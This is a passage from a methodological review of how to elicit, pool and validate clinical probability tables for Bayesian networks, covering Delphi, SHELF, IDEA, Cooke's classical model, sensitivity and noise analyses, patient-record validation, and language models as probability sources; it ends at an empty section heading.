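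The agreement figure is hard to interpret. It appears to be the share of answers within one standard deviation of the mean. For normally distributed answers, that share is about 68% however far apart the experts are, because the standard deviation shrinks as their answers move closer together. In the invented row, three of the five answers for severe deterioration lie within one standard deviation of the mean both before and after clinician D's correction, so agreement stays at 60% while the standard deviation falls from 18 points to 8. The standard deviation is a better measure of whether a Delphi round has brought the experts' answers closer together.

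Soares and colleagues note that Delphi has no established definition of consensus, and that studies eliciting single values have defined it as anywhere from 51% to 80% agreement. A team should choose its definition before it sees any answers.

The tables in the personality disorder paper give the mean of the final answers without any measure of spread. One antisocial symptom has a probability of 76.4% with the disorder and 11.4% without any disorder. The ratio of the two is 6.7, so the symptom is on the paper's list of those most useful for confirming a diagnosis, which requires a ratio of at least 5. If the seven answers for people without a disorder ranged from 5% to 20%, the ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 15. The team had already calculated standard deviations to send to the psychologists, so printing them would have taken one more column per probability.

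### SHELF and agreement by discussion

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, brings experts together to agree on one distribution. Williams and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The facilitator trains the experts and gives them a practice problem.
2. The experts declare their interests and describe their expertise and evidence.
3. Each expert privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles, and the facilitator fits a curve to them.
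4. The facilitator shows the curves to the group, and the experts explain their differences.
5. The group agrees on a distribution, hears what it implies, and revises it if necessary.

Experts may never come to hold the same belief, so under SHELF they judge what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Clinician E can then accept a group distribution centred on 52% while keeping a personal estimate of 40%.

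The main advantage of group discussion is that experts hear one another's reasons, so they can correct misreadings and share evidence. However, all the experts have to be free at the same time, a forceful one can sway the rest, and the facilitator needs experience. Soares and colleagues also warn that consensus can make the final distribution artificially narrow. Time is a serious obstacle for a full probability table, since the 27 rows of the invented example would take four and a half hours at ten minutes a row. A team could instead discuss only the anchor rows and any others with a large standard deviation.

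*Elicitation of expert prior opinion to design the BARJDM trial* (Papadopoulou, Martin and colleagues, 2024) shows how discussion and new evidence can each affect experts' estimates. It reports a two-day meeting of ten British consultants. The trial compares a newer drug, baricitinib, with the standard treatment, methotrexate, in juvenile dermatomyositis, a rare inflammatory disease of muscle and skin. The consultants estimated how likely a patient was to have inactive disease and be off steroids after a year.

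They answered alone, went through their answers privately with a statistician and then presented them to the group. After a long discussion and a night's reflection, they agreed on a provisional estimate. The organisers then presented published results for 176 patients who had taken baricitinib or a related drug, and the group revised its answers:

| | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
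| Response to methotrexate | 23% | 23% |
| Chance that baricitinib is better | 87% | 90% |
| Chance that it at least doubles the odds of response | 60% | 70% |
| Implied response to baricitinib | 41% | 55% |
| Equivalent sample size | 30 patients | 22 patients |

The estimate for the familiar drug stayed the same, and the one for the newer drug, baricitinib, rose by 14 points. Fairly small changes in two answers caused this rise, because the team calculated the response to baricitinib from them instead of asking for it directly. The consultants also became less certain, so reading more evidence does not always narrow a distribution. The published results came from uncontrolled reports on patients whose disease had resisted treatment, whereas the trial will recruit newly diagnosed patients. Papadopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that publication bias may have made the experts too optimistic.

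All ten consultants agreed with both versions. The article's tables give the group's answers but not the ten individual ones, so the unanimous agreement could reflect anything from nearly identical views to a large compromise. The group's distribution was wider than the individual ones, which suggests that the consultants allowed for their differences.

The meeting followed a template from the earlier trial in childhood polyarteritis nodosa. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2014) explain in *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* that the team preferred discussion to a formula because its 15 experts had different specialties and different experience of the two drugs. The experts might therefore reasonably give some colleagues' views more weight, in ways that are hard to put into an equation. The facilitator still offered the mean and median of the individual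 answers as a starting point for the group.

Hampson and colleagues also report how much two of the experts disagreed. One expected 65% of children to go into remission on the standard drug and gave a 63% chance that the new drug was better. The other expected 85% to go into remission and gave a 20% chance that the new drug was better. The researchers refer readers to a companion paper for every expert's final answers, which makes the consensus much easier to criticise.

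### IDEA and the influenza network

The IDEA protocol keeps the discussion but drops the requirement to agree. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, set out the process:

1. Each expert investigates the question and gives a private estimate with reasons.
2. Everyone sees an anonymous plot of the estimates and reads the reasons.
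3. The group discusses the differences and looks for arguments on both sides.
4. Each expert gives a second private estimate.
5. The analyst combines the second estimates by a formula, usually the simple average.

According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol, the discussion should settle what the terms mean, but the group does not seek consensus. Scores stay anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure. This would suit the invented row, because clinician D would learn what "severe" means and clinician E could stay at 40% without having to defend it in public.

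IDEA requires two rounds of answers for every question, and experts may still move their answers towards the group's average after seeing it. The analyst also has to choose a pooling formula. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, attribute the slow uptake of structured protocols to a shortage of examples showing how to apply them with limited time and money.

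Sahin, Phung and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Surveillance and Stakeholder Insights to Predict Influenza Epidemics*, used a similar two-round process for a Bayesian network of influenza in Queensland. The panel had two epidemiologists, two infectious disease physicians and a climate scientist. In the first round, each expert independently judged a best, a typical and a worst case for each table. In the second, they revised their estimates after seeing the group's answers and the evidence. Any gap above 20% led to a facilitated discussion. The team also checked that the probabilities moved in a sensible direction from row to row, and compared them with published studies.

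A fixed threshold is easy to apply and focuses the discussion on the rows that need it most, but the paper's methods section does not state whether 20% means percentage points or a relative difference. Estimates of 40% and 50% are only 10 points apart, but the higher is 25% above the lower. If the threshold is in points, it will miss important disagreements about rare events. In the X-ray example, lowering the rate of positive results in patients without cancer from 10% to 1%, a difference of only 9 points, raised the probability of cancer from 39% to 87%. A threshold on the log-odds scale, or a rule that one answer must not be more than twice another, would catch this difference. The methods section also doesn't report how many gaps passed the threshold, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed at the start.

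### Cooke's classical model

The methods so far treat the experts as equals or let the group decide whom to believe. Roger Cooke's classical model instead tests the experts and gives more weight to those who do well. They answer calibration questions, also called seed questions, whose answers only the analyst knows. For example, a clinical panel might estimate what percentage of adults admitted with pneumonia in their region died last year.

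For each question, the expert usually gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. With *N* questions, an observed share *s*ₖ in each bin and an expected share *p*ₖ, the analyst calculates

*T* = 2*N* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. It comes from a chi-squared distribution, here with three degrees of freedom. The score falls steeply as an expert's 90% ranges miss more of the true answers. For ten questions:

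| True answers in each bin | Outside the 90% range | *T* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

A separate information score is higher for narrower distributions. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst usually chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled distribution the best score on the same questions. If two experts give equally informative answers, the one with two misses gets about eight times the weight of the one with four.

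This approach is attractive because it checks the experts against facts, but experts can do poorly on that check. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) reanalysed 45 published studies and found that 75% of the 453 experts had a calibration score below 0.05. The model typically gives almost all the weight to one or two people, as it did in the haemophilia study, where 17 of 19 experts received none.

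Good calibration questions are hard to find, and it isn't clear how many a panel needs. The studies in Calleo's sample used between 7 and 21, with a median of 10. Williams and colleagues cite one author who thinks the model probably needs more than ten, and others who calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If all ten concern deaths from infection at different hospitals in the same winter, and influenza was unusually severe that year, most of the true values will be higher than anyone expected. A good expert will then look bad because of one surprise. In three social science studies, Calleo estimates that sets of 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the figure depends on how one models the dependence. Using questions about different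 years and conditions would reduce the problem.

### Do performance weights beat a simple average?

The most impressive figure in favour of performance weights comes from Cooke and Goossens, who compared weighting methods in 45 studies and found that Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison used the same formula and the same calibration questions that had set the weights. Both choices would tend to favour Cooke's weights.

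Cross-validation is a fairer test. The analyst sets the weights using some of the calibration questions and scores the pooled answers on the rest. The advantage of performance weights over equal weights then shrinks. Williams and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 datasets in which equal weights had a 3% larger error, and another study in which the two methods performed similarly. Hanea and colleagues read the cross-validation evidence as favouring performance weights. They add that all of this evidence concerns distributions for measurable quantities, and that weighting experts by their probabilities for single events would take many more calibration questions.

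An entry in a clinical table can count as a measurable quantity, because it is the share of some group of patients. A team could therefore use the classical model if it asked experts for percentiles. The Utrecht group could not have used it, because it asked only for single probabilities.

Calleo's simulations, which used eight artificial experts, 20 calibration questions and 40 new questions, suggest that the cut-off may be part of the problem. Performance weights without a cut-off reduced the error on the new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the best-scoring cut-off, they did between about 1% worse and 6% better than equal weights. Excluding most of the panel apparently wastes much of the information from the calibration questions. Real experts may behave differently from simulated ones, but a team that wants to use performance weights should at least try them without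 a cut-off.

In the work reviewed here, only Williams and colleagues directly compared the classical model with SHELF. Three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten calibration questions, first alone and then as a group. For each question, the researchers calculated the classical model's weights from the other nine.

| | Squared error of the median | Logarithmic score | Quadratic score |
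|---|---|---|---|
| Better result | lower | lower | higher |
| Best single specialist | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on two measures and the classical model on one. With three specialists and ten questions, the differences could easily be due to chance. SHELF also had an advantage unrelated to its rules for reaching agreement, because the specialists were seeing the questions for the second time and a facilitator was there to explain them.

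In this study, the classical model gave the three specialists weights of 0, 0.52 and 0.48. Without the four questions that asked for answers per 100,000 people, the weights would have been 0.45, 0.26 and 0.29, so the specialist who received no weight would have received the most. A misunderstanding of the scale may have caused this difference. The classical model doesn't require experts to discuss anything, so an analyst should check for misread questions before calculating the weights.

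Teams without calibration questions could weight experts by other signs of good judgement. Hanea and colleagues tried measures such as the quality of experts' reasoning, their willingness to change their minds and their prior knowledge. Most of the weighting methods performed about equally well, and most did better than the plain mean or median. Their experts were predicting events, such as whether a published finding would replicate, so the weights may not carry over to clinical probability tables.

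For a panel of about five clinicians, the most sensible method is probably to collect answers privately, discuss the rows where they differ most, collect private answers again and take a simple average. This takes less effort than reaching full consensus, corrects misreadings, and doesn't rely on ten or so calibration questions to decide which experts to trust. If the disease is so rare that each expert has only part of the relevant knowledge, reaching agreement by discussion becomes more useful.

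### When the clinicians still disagree

Experts' answers don't have to be pooled. Sahlin and colleagues describe running a separate network for each scenario when merging the scenarios makes little sense. A team could do the same with each clinician's tables, or with one set per hospital. The disagreement matters for a patient only if the versions lead to different treatments, and in that case the user should know about it.

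Separate networks also show how the experts' disagreement affects the diagnosis, which pooled tables hide. Suppose one expert in the X-ray example puts the rate of positive results in patients without cancer at 1% and another puts it at 19%. A network that uses their mean, 10%, gives a patient with a positive X-ray a 39% probability of cancer. The experts' separate networks would give 87% and 25%, which average 56%. Neither 39% nor 56% is a good summary of two such different opinions, so a doctor would be better served by seeing both experts' results.

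### What to keep

For severe deterioration in the worst-case row, the team could keep the following:

| Clinician | First answer | Second answer | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | no change |
| B | 55% | 55% | no change |
| C | 60% | 60% | no change; mostly sees patients already in intensive care |
| D | 87% | 55% | had counted closer monitoring as severe |
| E | 40% | 40% | dissents; a nurse reviews frail patients early at hospital 2 |
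| **Mean** | **58%** | **52%** | |
| **Standard deviation** | **18 points** | **8 points** | |

The team should keep these items for every row that the experts answered:

- **Each expert's answers before and after discussion**, including any blanks. The first answers show how much the experts disagreed before they influenced one another.
- **The spread of both sets of answers**, as a standard deviation or, for a small panel, simply the lowest and highest answer.
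- **The pooling rule**, including the weights, any rescaling and how the team treated zeros. If the team used calibration questions, it should also keep the questions, the true values and every expert's score.
- **The rule for ending the discussion**, such as the number of rounds or the definition of consensus, and the date on which the team chose it.
- **Any evidence that the organisers presented between rounds**, so that readers can see what the experts had read when they changed their minds.
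- **Dissent, with the reason in the expert's own words.** Clinician E's comment tells another hospital that 52% may be too high if it also has a nurse who reviews frail patients early.

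## Checking the elicited numbers against the model and against patients

Clinicians answer one question at a time, but the network uses all their answers together. Mistakes that nobody noticed in a single row can become obvious once the tables are in the model. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, so that nobody uses patient data to find a typing error.

### Checks that need no patient data

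Every row of a probability table has to add up to 100%. The cardiologists who estimated the signs of heart disease in newborns gave ranges, and the midpoints often didn't. For the main problem in babies with aortic stenosis, the midpoints were 92.5% and 4.5%, a total of 97%. Spiegelhalter and colleagues divided both by 0.97 to get 95.4% and 4.6%. Rescaling is harmless when the total is only three points off. If a row adds up to 80% or 125%, the clinician has probably misunderstood something and should review the row.

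The next check is whether the probabilities change in the expected direction. In the invented deterioration table, making one parent a step worse while the other two stay the same should not make severe deterioration less likely. Each of the three parents has two such steps for each of the nine combinations of the other two, so there are 54 comparisons, which a spreadsheet can do at once. A reversal isn't always an error, but the clinicians should be able to explain it. For example, patients with severe infections may go straight to intensive care and deteriorate less often as a result.

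The network also combines the tables into probabilities that nobody gave, some of which clinicians may know well. The X-ray example implies that 15.4% of patients have a positive X-ray. If a radiologist replies that the true figure is about 8%, at least one of the three inputs must be wrong. If the other two are right, the rate of positive results in patients without cancer must be (0.08 − 0.0608) / 0.936, or about 2%, instead of 10%. The probability of cancer after a positive X-ray would be 76% instead of 39%.

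Another way to get such figures is to enter a disease state and read the network's probabilities for the other variables. Van der Gaag and Renooij did this for the oesophageal network in *On the Evaluation of Probabilistic Networks*. The probability that the tumour had reached the third of four depths was 64% given stage IVA and 67% given stage IVB, and the probabilities of the other depths were also similar. Depth therefore does little to distinguish these two stages in the network, and an oncologist can judge whether that is true of the disease.

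The clinicians can describe a few test patients and write down the output they expect from the network. They should do this before they see the actual output, because it is easy to justify a number after seeing it. Adding one finding to a test patient shows whether the output moves in the right direction.

### Changing one entry at a time

A one-way sensitivity analysis varies one table entry and records how the network's output changes. The other entries in the same row shrink or grow to keep the total at 100%, and everything else stays fixed.

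Take a patient in the invented example with a severe infection and a long delay, whose frailty nobody has assessed yet. Suppose that 30% of such patients have low frailty, 40% medium and 30% high, and that the table puts the probability of severe deterioration at 20% for low frailty and 35% for medium. The entry for high frailty, *x*, is the one that the five clinicians disagreed about. The patient's risk is

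0.3 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.3*x* = 0.20 + 0.3*x*

After their discussion, the clinicians' answers ranged from 40% to 60%:

| Value of *x* | Risk if frailty is unknown | Risk if frailty is high |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (clinician E) | 32% | 40% |
| 52% (mean) | 36% | 52% |
| 60% (clinician C) | 38% | 60% |

If the hospital moves patients to a high-dependency unit when their risk is above 30%, the disagreement doesn't matter, because every answer leads to a move. If the threshold is 50%, it still doesn't matter for the patient with unknown frailty, who stays on the ward whichever clinician is right. But a patient known to be very frail would stay on the ward according to clinician E and move according to clinician C.

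The output follows a straight line here because the network is reasoning along the arrows. When it reasons back from a finding to a disease, the line becomes a curve. In the X-ray example, with *x* as the rate of positive results in patients without cancer, the probability of cancer after a positive X-ray is

0.0608 / (0.0608 + 0.936*x*)

Suppose again that one expert puts *x* at 1% and another at 19%, which makes the probability of cancer 87% or 25%. If doctors order a scan when that probability is above 20%, both answers lead to a scan, since *x* would have to exceed 26% to change the decision. If they instead go straight to a biopsy when the probability is above 50%, they would do so only if *x* is below 6.5%. A second session would then only need to settle whether *x* is above or below 6.5%, which is easier than settling its exact value.

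The curve is also much steeper near zero. The output falls at a rate of about 12 points for each point added to *x* when *x* is around 1%, compared with about one point when *x* is around 19%.

### Choosing what to ask again

The Utrecht team had told its two oncologists that it would refine only the most influential of their rough answers. Van der Gaag and colleagues planned to identify these by sensitivity analysis and elicit them again with slower, more careful methods. They would repeat the cycle until the network behaved satisfactorily, further questions were no longer worth the effort, or the experts had no more knowledge to give. *Using sensitivity analysis for efficient quantification of a belief network* (Coupé, Peek and colleagues, 1999) covers the same use of the method.

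When choosing which entries need a second session, it is better to multiply each entry's effect by its range of plausible values than to use the effect alone. An entry can have a large effect but a value that everyone knows well. In the deterioration example, an effect of 0.3 times a range of 20 points gives a possible change of 6 points when frailty is unknown. The range should cover each expert's own uncertainty as well as the disagreement between experts, because they may all agree on a guess.

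Testing 900 entries at ten values each for 156 patients would require a simple program to run the network 1.4 million times. *Practicable Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Belief Networks*, by Coupé and van der Gaag, reduces this work by using the graph to identify entries that can't affect a given output.

### Adding noise to whole networks

One-way analysis can't show what happens when hundreds of entries are wrong at once. Researchers have studied this by distorting whole networks, and their results seem to conflict.

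In *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (2013, first presented in 1996), Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues used three parts, of 42, 146 and 245 nodes, from a large network for liver and bile diseases. They converted each probability to base-10 log-odds, added random noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 1, 2 or 3, and converted it back. This is a lot of noise, since even at σ = 1 a shift of one standard deviation turns 80% into 98% or 29%.

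The researchers added the noise separately to the disease-to-finding links, the leaks and the prior probabilities. Ten random versions of each combination, plus the three originals, made 273 networks. They simulated the test patients, so they knew which diseases each one had. They measured the average probability that a network gave to each disease's true status, present or absent. This average was 0.978 without noise and with all the findings entered.

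Even very large amounts of noise lowered the average only modestly. Noise in the links did the most damage and made the networks miss diseases, while noise in the leaks caused false alarms. Henrion and colleagues concluded that having the right findings, diseases and arrows matters more than having precise numbers. They warned that networks for prediction might be more sensitive than networks for diagnosis, and that they had not tested the systematic biases of human experts.

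Onisko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, added the same kind of noise to the probabilities in eight medical networks and counted how often the most probable diagnosis was correct for real patients. The largest network was Hepar II, a 70-node network for liver disorders whose probabilities came from the records of 699 patients. Accuracy hardly changed when the noise parameter σ was below about 0.2, but fell in all eight networks as the noise increased.

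At σ = 0.2, a shift of one standard deviation changes 50% to 61% or 39%. On the same scale, the standard deviation of the five clinicians' answers for severe deterioration fell from 0.38 before discussion to 0.13 afterwards. The discussion therefore reduced their disagreement to a level that these networks tolerated well, although the standard deviation would not detect an error that all five shared.

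### What rounding does to small probabilities

In an earlier paper, Onisko and Druzdzel, in *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*, rounded all 2,139 probabilities in Hepar II to coarser and coarser scales. They then repeated the test with the resulting zeros replaced by very small values, such as 0.001:

| Values allowed | Zeros after rounding | Correct diagnoses, zeros kept | Correct diagnoses, zeros replaced |
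|---|---|---|---|
| every 1% | 116 | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| every 10% | 400 | 29.5% | 58.2% |
| every 20% | 605 | 21.9% | 57.5% |
| 0%, 50%, 100% | 1,056 | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| 0%, 100% | 1,453 | 16.1% | 47.9% |

Rounding to the nearest 10% halved the accuracy, and almost all of the loss came from probabilities rounded to zero, which no other evidence can raise. When the zeros were replaced, the network lost only 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. The pair studied the question again in *Impact of precision of Bayesian network parameters on accuracy* (2013), and their 2024 article describes the effect of rounding in that study as minimal.

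The same problem can arise in elicited tables, because experts also round. Most of the oesophageal network's probabilities were multiples of 5%, and most of its zeros reflected experts' judgement rather than impossibility by definition. Checking each zero and replacing those that mean "very rare" with small probabilities is probably the most useful way for a modeller to spend an hour on a finished network.

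### Why the studies seem to disagree

The two groups' findings differ mainly because they measured different things. When Onisko and Druzdzel repeated the 1996 test on Hepar II, the average probability of the true diagnosis rose as they added noise, probably because noise tends to raise the prior probabilities of rare diseases. But for individual patients, the order of the most probable diagnoses changed.

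An example from Henrion and colleagues shows how an average can hide this. In a group of patients, 70% have a disease. System A gives every patient a probability of 70%. System B gives a random half of them 100% and the other half 40%. Both systems give the truth an average probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 (the paper prints 0.56). But if doctors treat everyone above 50%, they treat the whole group under system A and only a random half of it under system B.

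The networks also differed, since the 1996 networks consisted entirely of noisy-OR tables, while only about half of Hepar II's nodes come close to the noisy-MAX version of that formula. Onisko and Druzdzel think this mattered less than the choice of measure. The rounding result differs because noise on the log-odds scale can make a small probability smaller but never zero, so the noise studies didn't test the most harmful error, which was setting small probabilities to zero.

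Onisko and Druzdzel also tried biased noise. Making the probabilities too extreme, as overconfident experts do, reduced accuracy the least, and making them too moderate reduced it the most. This doesn't show that overconfidence is safe in a clinic, because their test counts only whether the top diagnosis is right, and a correct diagnosis with a probability of 95% instead of 70% could still lead to the wrong treatment. Their results are more useful for planning a second session, because they show which tables are most sensitive to errors. In Hepar II, noise reduced accuracy the most when it was in the tables for laboratory tests, and noise in the disease tables also mattered.

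All these experiments treat the original numbers as correct, so they show how much error a network can tolerate but not how much the experts made.

### The oesophageal network and its patients

Only patient data can reveal an error that all the experts share. The Utrecht team had kept its hospital records for this purpose. In the first test, van der Gaag and colleagues entered each patient's test results into the network and compared the most probable of the six cancer stages with the stage in the record. The two matched for 94 of 155 patients (61%). Agreement was lowest for stage IVB, the most advanced, where the network's most probable stage differed from the record for about 70% of patients. Among patients in the other stages, the two matched for 68%.

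The team knew that the records were biased and inconsistent and that their gaps were not random, so a mismatch could come from a problem in the record. A later paper, *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Model for Staging of Oesophageal Carcinoma*, reports that the model's stage matched the recorded stage in only 80 of 156 patients (51%). When the team examined the mismatches, the oncologists now thought that the recorded stage was wrong for 10 patients. Some records combined test results from before surgery with a stage based on what the surgeon found. Many stated that the cancer had reached certain lymph nodes without naming the test that had shown it.

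The team corrected the records, entered the facts that had no named test, and added three variables for missing tests. The match rose to 132 of 156 patients (85%) in the 2002 article and to 134 (86%) in the other paper, for which the team entered more of these facts. That paper warns that its figure is probably slightly too high, because the team treated the extra facts as certain rather than as results of imperfect tests. Even so, the network had clearly captured something about the disease, since choosing stage III for every patient would have been right for about 30%.

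The 85% still does not come from an independent test. The team argued that its corrections did not favour the network because it had reviewed every record, including those that already matched. This review makes bias less likely, but the oncologists who supplied the probabilities also helped correct the records, and the team added the new variables after seeing where the network had failed on these same patients.

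Tuning can raise a network's score without improving the network. Suppose a team tries 20 versions on 50 patients, and every version would be right for 60% of patients in the long run. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 73% by luck. Real versions of one network make many of the same errors, so the effect would be smaller, but the team couldn't measure it without patients it hadn't used for tuning. It should set some records aside before it starts tuning, or collect new ones afterwards, ideally at another hospital.

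### Right stage, wrong numbers

An accurate network can contain many inaccurate probabilities. The Utrecht team could compare 368 of its elicited numbers with estimates from the records, and the other 532 were not checked. Only 250 of the 368, or 68%, lay inside the 95% confidence interval of the estimate, although these intervals were 25 points wide on average. Some of the 118 misses may not be the oncologists' errors. When none of the patients in a small group had a finding, the team's formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, so an expert who said 2% counts as wrong.

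Errors can also cancel each other out. Suppose an expert in the X-ray example says that 47.5% of patients with cancer and 5% of patients without it have a positive result, when the true figures are 95% and 10%. Both estimates are half the true values, so their ratio is correct and the network still gives the correct 39% probability of cancer after a positive X-ray. After a negative X-ray, however, it gives 3.6% instead of 0.4%, an error that testing only on patients with positive X-rays would miss.

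The percentage of correct answers also doesn't reflect how much probability the network gave to each stage. *Probabilistic Networks as Probabilistic Forecasters* (Van der Gaag and Renooij, 2003) describes two patients whose recorded stage was III. For one, the network gave stage III 36%, IVA 35% and IVB 29%, which counts as correct. For the other, it gave IIA 37.5% and III 37.1%, which counts as wrong. The Brier score uses all the probabilities, and it is slightly better for the "wrong" answer (0.56) than for the "correct" one (0.61). The score runs from 0 to 2 here, twice the range used for the newborns. Over all 156 patients, the network's average was 0.29, compared with 0.76 for a forecast that gives every patient the stage frequencies in the records.

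### The spinal pathology network

*Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support* describes a 38-variable network that estimates the risk of serious causes of low back pain. The researchers had no large set of patient records, so they tested the network in other ways. They had recruited 16 experts to choose the variables, connect them and estimate the probabilities using a web tool, with two workshops along the way. Eight experts missed the deadline for the second stage and took no further part, so at most eight can have supplied the probabilities.

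The team compared the network with published guidance and asked five spinal experts who had not helped build it to review its variables and arrows. The team also entered 19 baseline cases from publications and clinical practice, along with variations that added one symptom or the symptoms of another disease. For each condition, it calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network gives a higher risk to a random case with the condition than to a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

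| Condition | Agreement with outside experts (1 = complete) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Inflammatory condition | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Cauda equina syndrome (compressed nerves at the base of the spine) | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Cancer or other space-occupying lesion | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Fracture | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Infection | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Nerve root condition | 0.93 | 0.59 |

The outside experts noticed that the panel had linked fractures to bladder and bowel symptoms, which the published guidance does not list as signs of a fracture, and had left out cancer history, which it does list. Eliciting the probabilities more carefully would not have fixed this. But the same experts largely approved of the parts of the network for infection and nerve root conditions, where it did little better than guessing, so expert review is a poor substitute for testing on cases.

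The cases are weak evidence too. Sixteen of the 19 came from one consensus paper, which was also the team's main source of published guidance, and the perfect score for inflammatory conditions was based on very few cases. AUC measures only whether the network ranks cases correctly. A network that gave every case half its true risk would have the same AUC as one that gave the true risk, but a doctor who used it to refer patients above a fixed risk would miss some who need help. If the team uses these cases to repair the fracture node, it will need different ones to test the repair.

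## Language models as a source of probabilities

Some modellers now ask a large language model for probabilities that would otherwise come from clinicians. A large language model is a program, trained on a huge amount of text, that replies to a written request, called a prompt. It can fill in the probabilities for a small network in a few hours for a few dollars, but checking whether they are any good is much harder.

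### Helping the experts or replacing them

A language model can help with an elicitation without supplying any probabilities, for example by drafting the patient descriptions in the questions or summarising studies for the experts to read. In *Large language models with retrieval-augmented generation enhance expert modelling of Bayesian network*, Cypko, Salim and colleagues (2025) combined a model with a document search to support experts building a clinical network. Someone should check the summaries against the original papers, because a wrong figure could anchor the whole panel's estimates.

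If a language model supplies the probabilities, its answers go into the network's probability tables. A paper that mentions only "AI assistance" leaves unclear whether a model supplied any of them, so it should state which numbers came from a model.

### Asking for a table entry

*Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of prompt. Both describe the nodes, specify one combination of the parents' states and tell the model to give its reasoning before its answer. One kind asks for the probability of a single state, so a node with three states needs three prompts for each row of its probability table. The other asks for the whole row at once.

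If the modeller asks a language model for each probability in a row separately, the answers may not add up to 100%, in which case the modeller has to rescale them. Asking for the whole row at once takes fewer queries, but the first number the language model generates can influence the rest. Separate questions gave better probability tables for seven of the eight language models tested.

To generate text, a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word. Modellers should not use the probability of "yes" as the probability of the disease. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* states in its subtitle that the two are different. In tests by Nafar and colleagues, tables made from next-word probabilities were worse than random numbers.

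The same prompt can produce different answers because the program generates text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Many teams therefore send each prompt several times and average the results. Others ask for an interval or the parameters of a distribution.

A language model's answer can also serve as a prior to be updated with patient data. The calculation is the same as for a row of probabilities from a clinician, and it also requires choosing an equivalent sample size. *MoBayes* (2026) stores the model's probabilities in an ordinary table and does the updating outside the model, so people can inspect the numbers.

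### Tests on complete networks

Nafar and colleagues had eight models fill in the probability tables of 80 published networks on subjects from healthcare to finance. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each result was from the published tables. With one question per state, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 all did better than a uniform table, which gives every state the same probability. GPT-4o did best overall and on the medical networks.

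A uniform table is a very weak baseline, since any clinician knows that the states of most variables are not equally likely. The published tables are also an imperfect standard, because some networks in the collection got their probabilities from experts. For those networks, a close match shows agreement with the experts rather than with patient data.

The researchers then used GPT-4o's answers as a prior and combined them with simulated cases drawn from each published network. With 3 to 30 cases, the combination came closer to the published tables than the cases alone or the cases with a uniform prior. With 10,000 cases, the cases alone came closest. The prior's equivalent sample size was one divided by the number of cases, so with 30 cases it counted as a thirtieth of one case. At that weight, GPT-4o's answers affected almost only the rows with no cases.

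A second test used nine real datasets and measured how well the networks classified new cases. The scores below run from 0 to 1, with rare and common classes counting equally:

| Training cases | Learned graph, data alone | Learned graph, with GPT-4o prior | Simple graph, data alone | Simple graph, with GPT-4o prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
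| all | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The gains with 10 and 20 cases were statistically significant across three language models, but they may be somewhat overstated. The researchers chose the weight of the prior by testing three values on the rest of the training data, and a hospital with only 10 patients would not have that extra data.

*ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test of clinical probabilities, had less encouraging results. It used Gemini 3.8 Flash to supply noisy-OR parameters for a diagnostic network and compared the model's disease-to-symptom probabilities with those calculated from one million synthetic patients. The model's average divergence was 0.38, only slightly better than the 0.41 for random numbers from a fitted normal distribution. Random numbers between 0 and 1 had an average divergence of 0.50.

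The team could not judge Gemini's estimates of how common each disease is, because the estimates were for the general population and the dataset contained only people who were ill. A prompt needs to state the population clearly, just as a question to a clinician does.

The finished network was also overconfident. The Brier score for its top diagnosis was 0.39, and it improved to 0.22 when the team made all the probabilities less extreme using a single factor learned from other cases. In a separate test, the team replaced parts of the network with versions calculated from the million patients and measured how highly a small language model using the network ranked the correct diagnosis. Replacing the arrows raised the ranking score from 0.54 to 0.67, and then replacing the probabilities raised it only to 0.70. This fits Henrion and colleagues' conclusion that arrows matter more than precise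 numbers, although the probabilities may have gained less because they were replaced last.

### Priors for trials and small datasets

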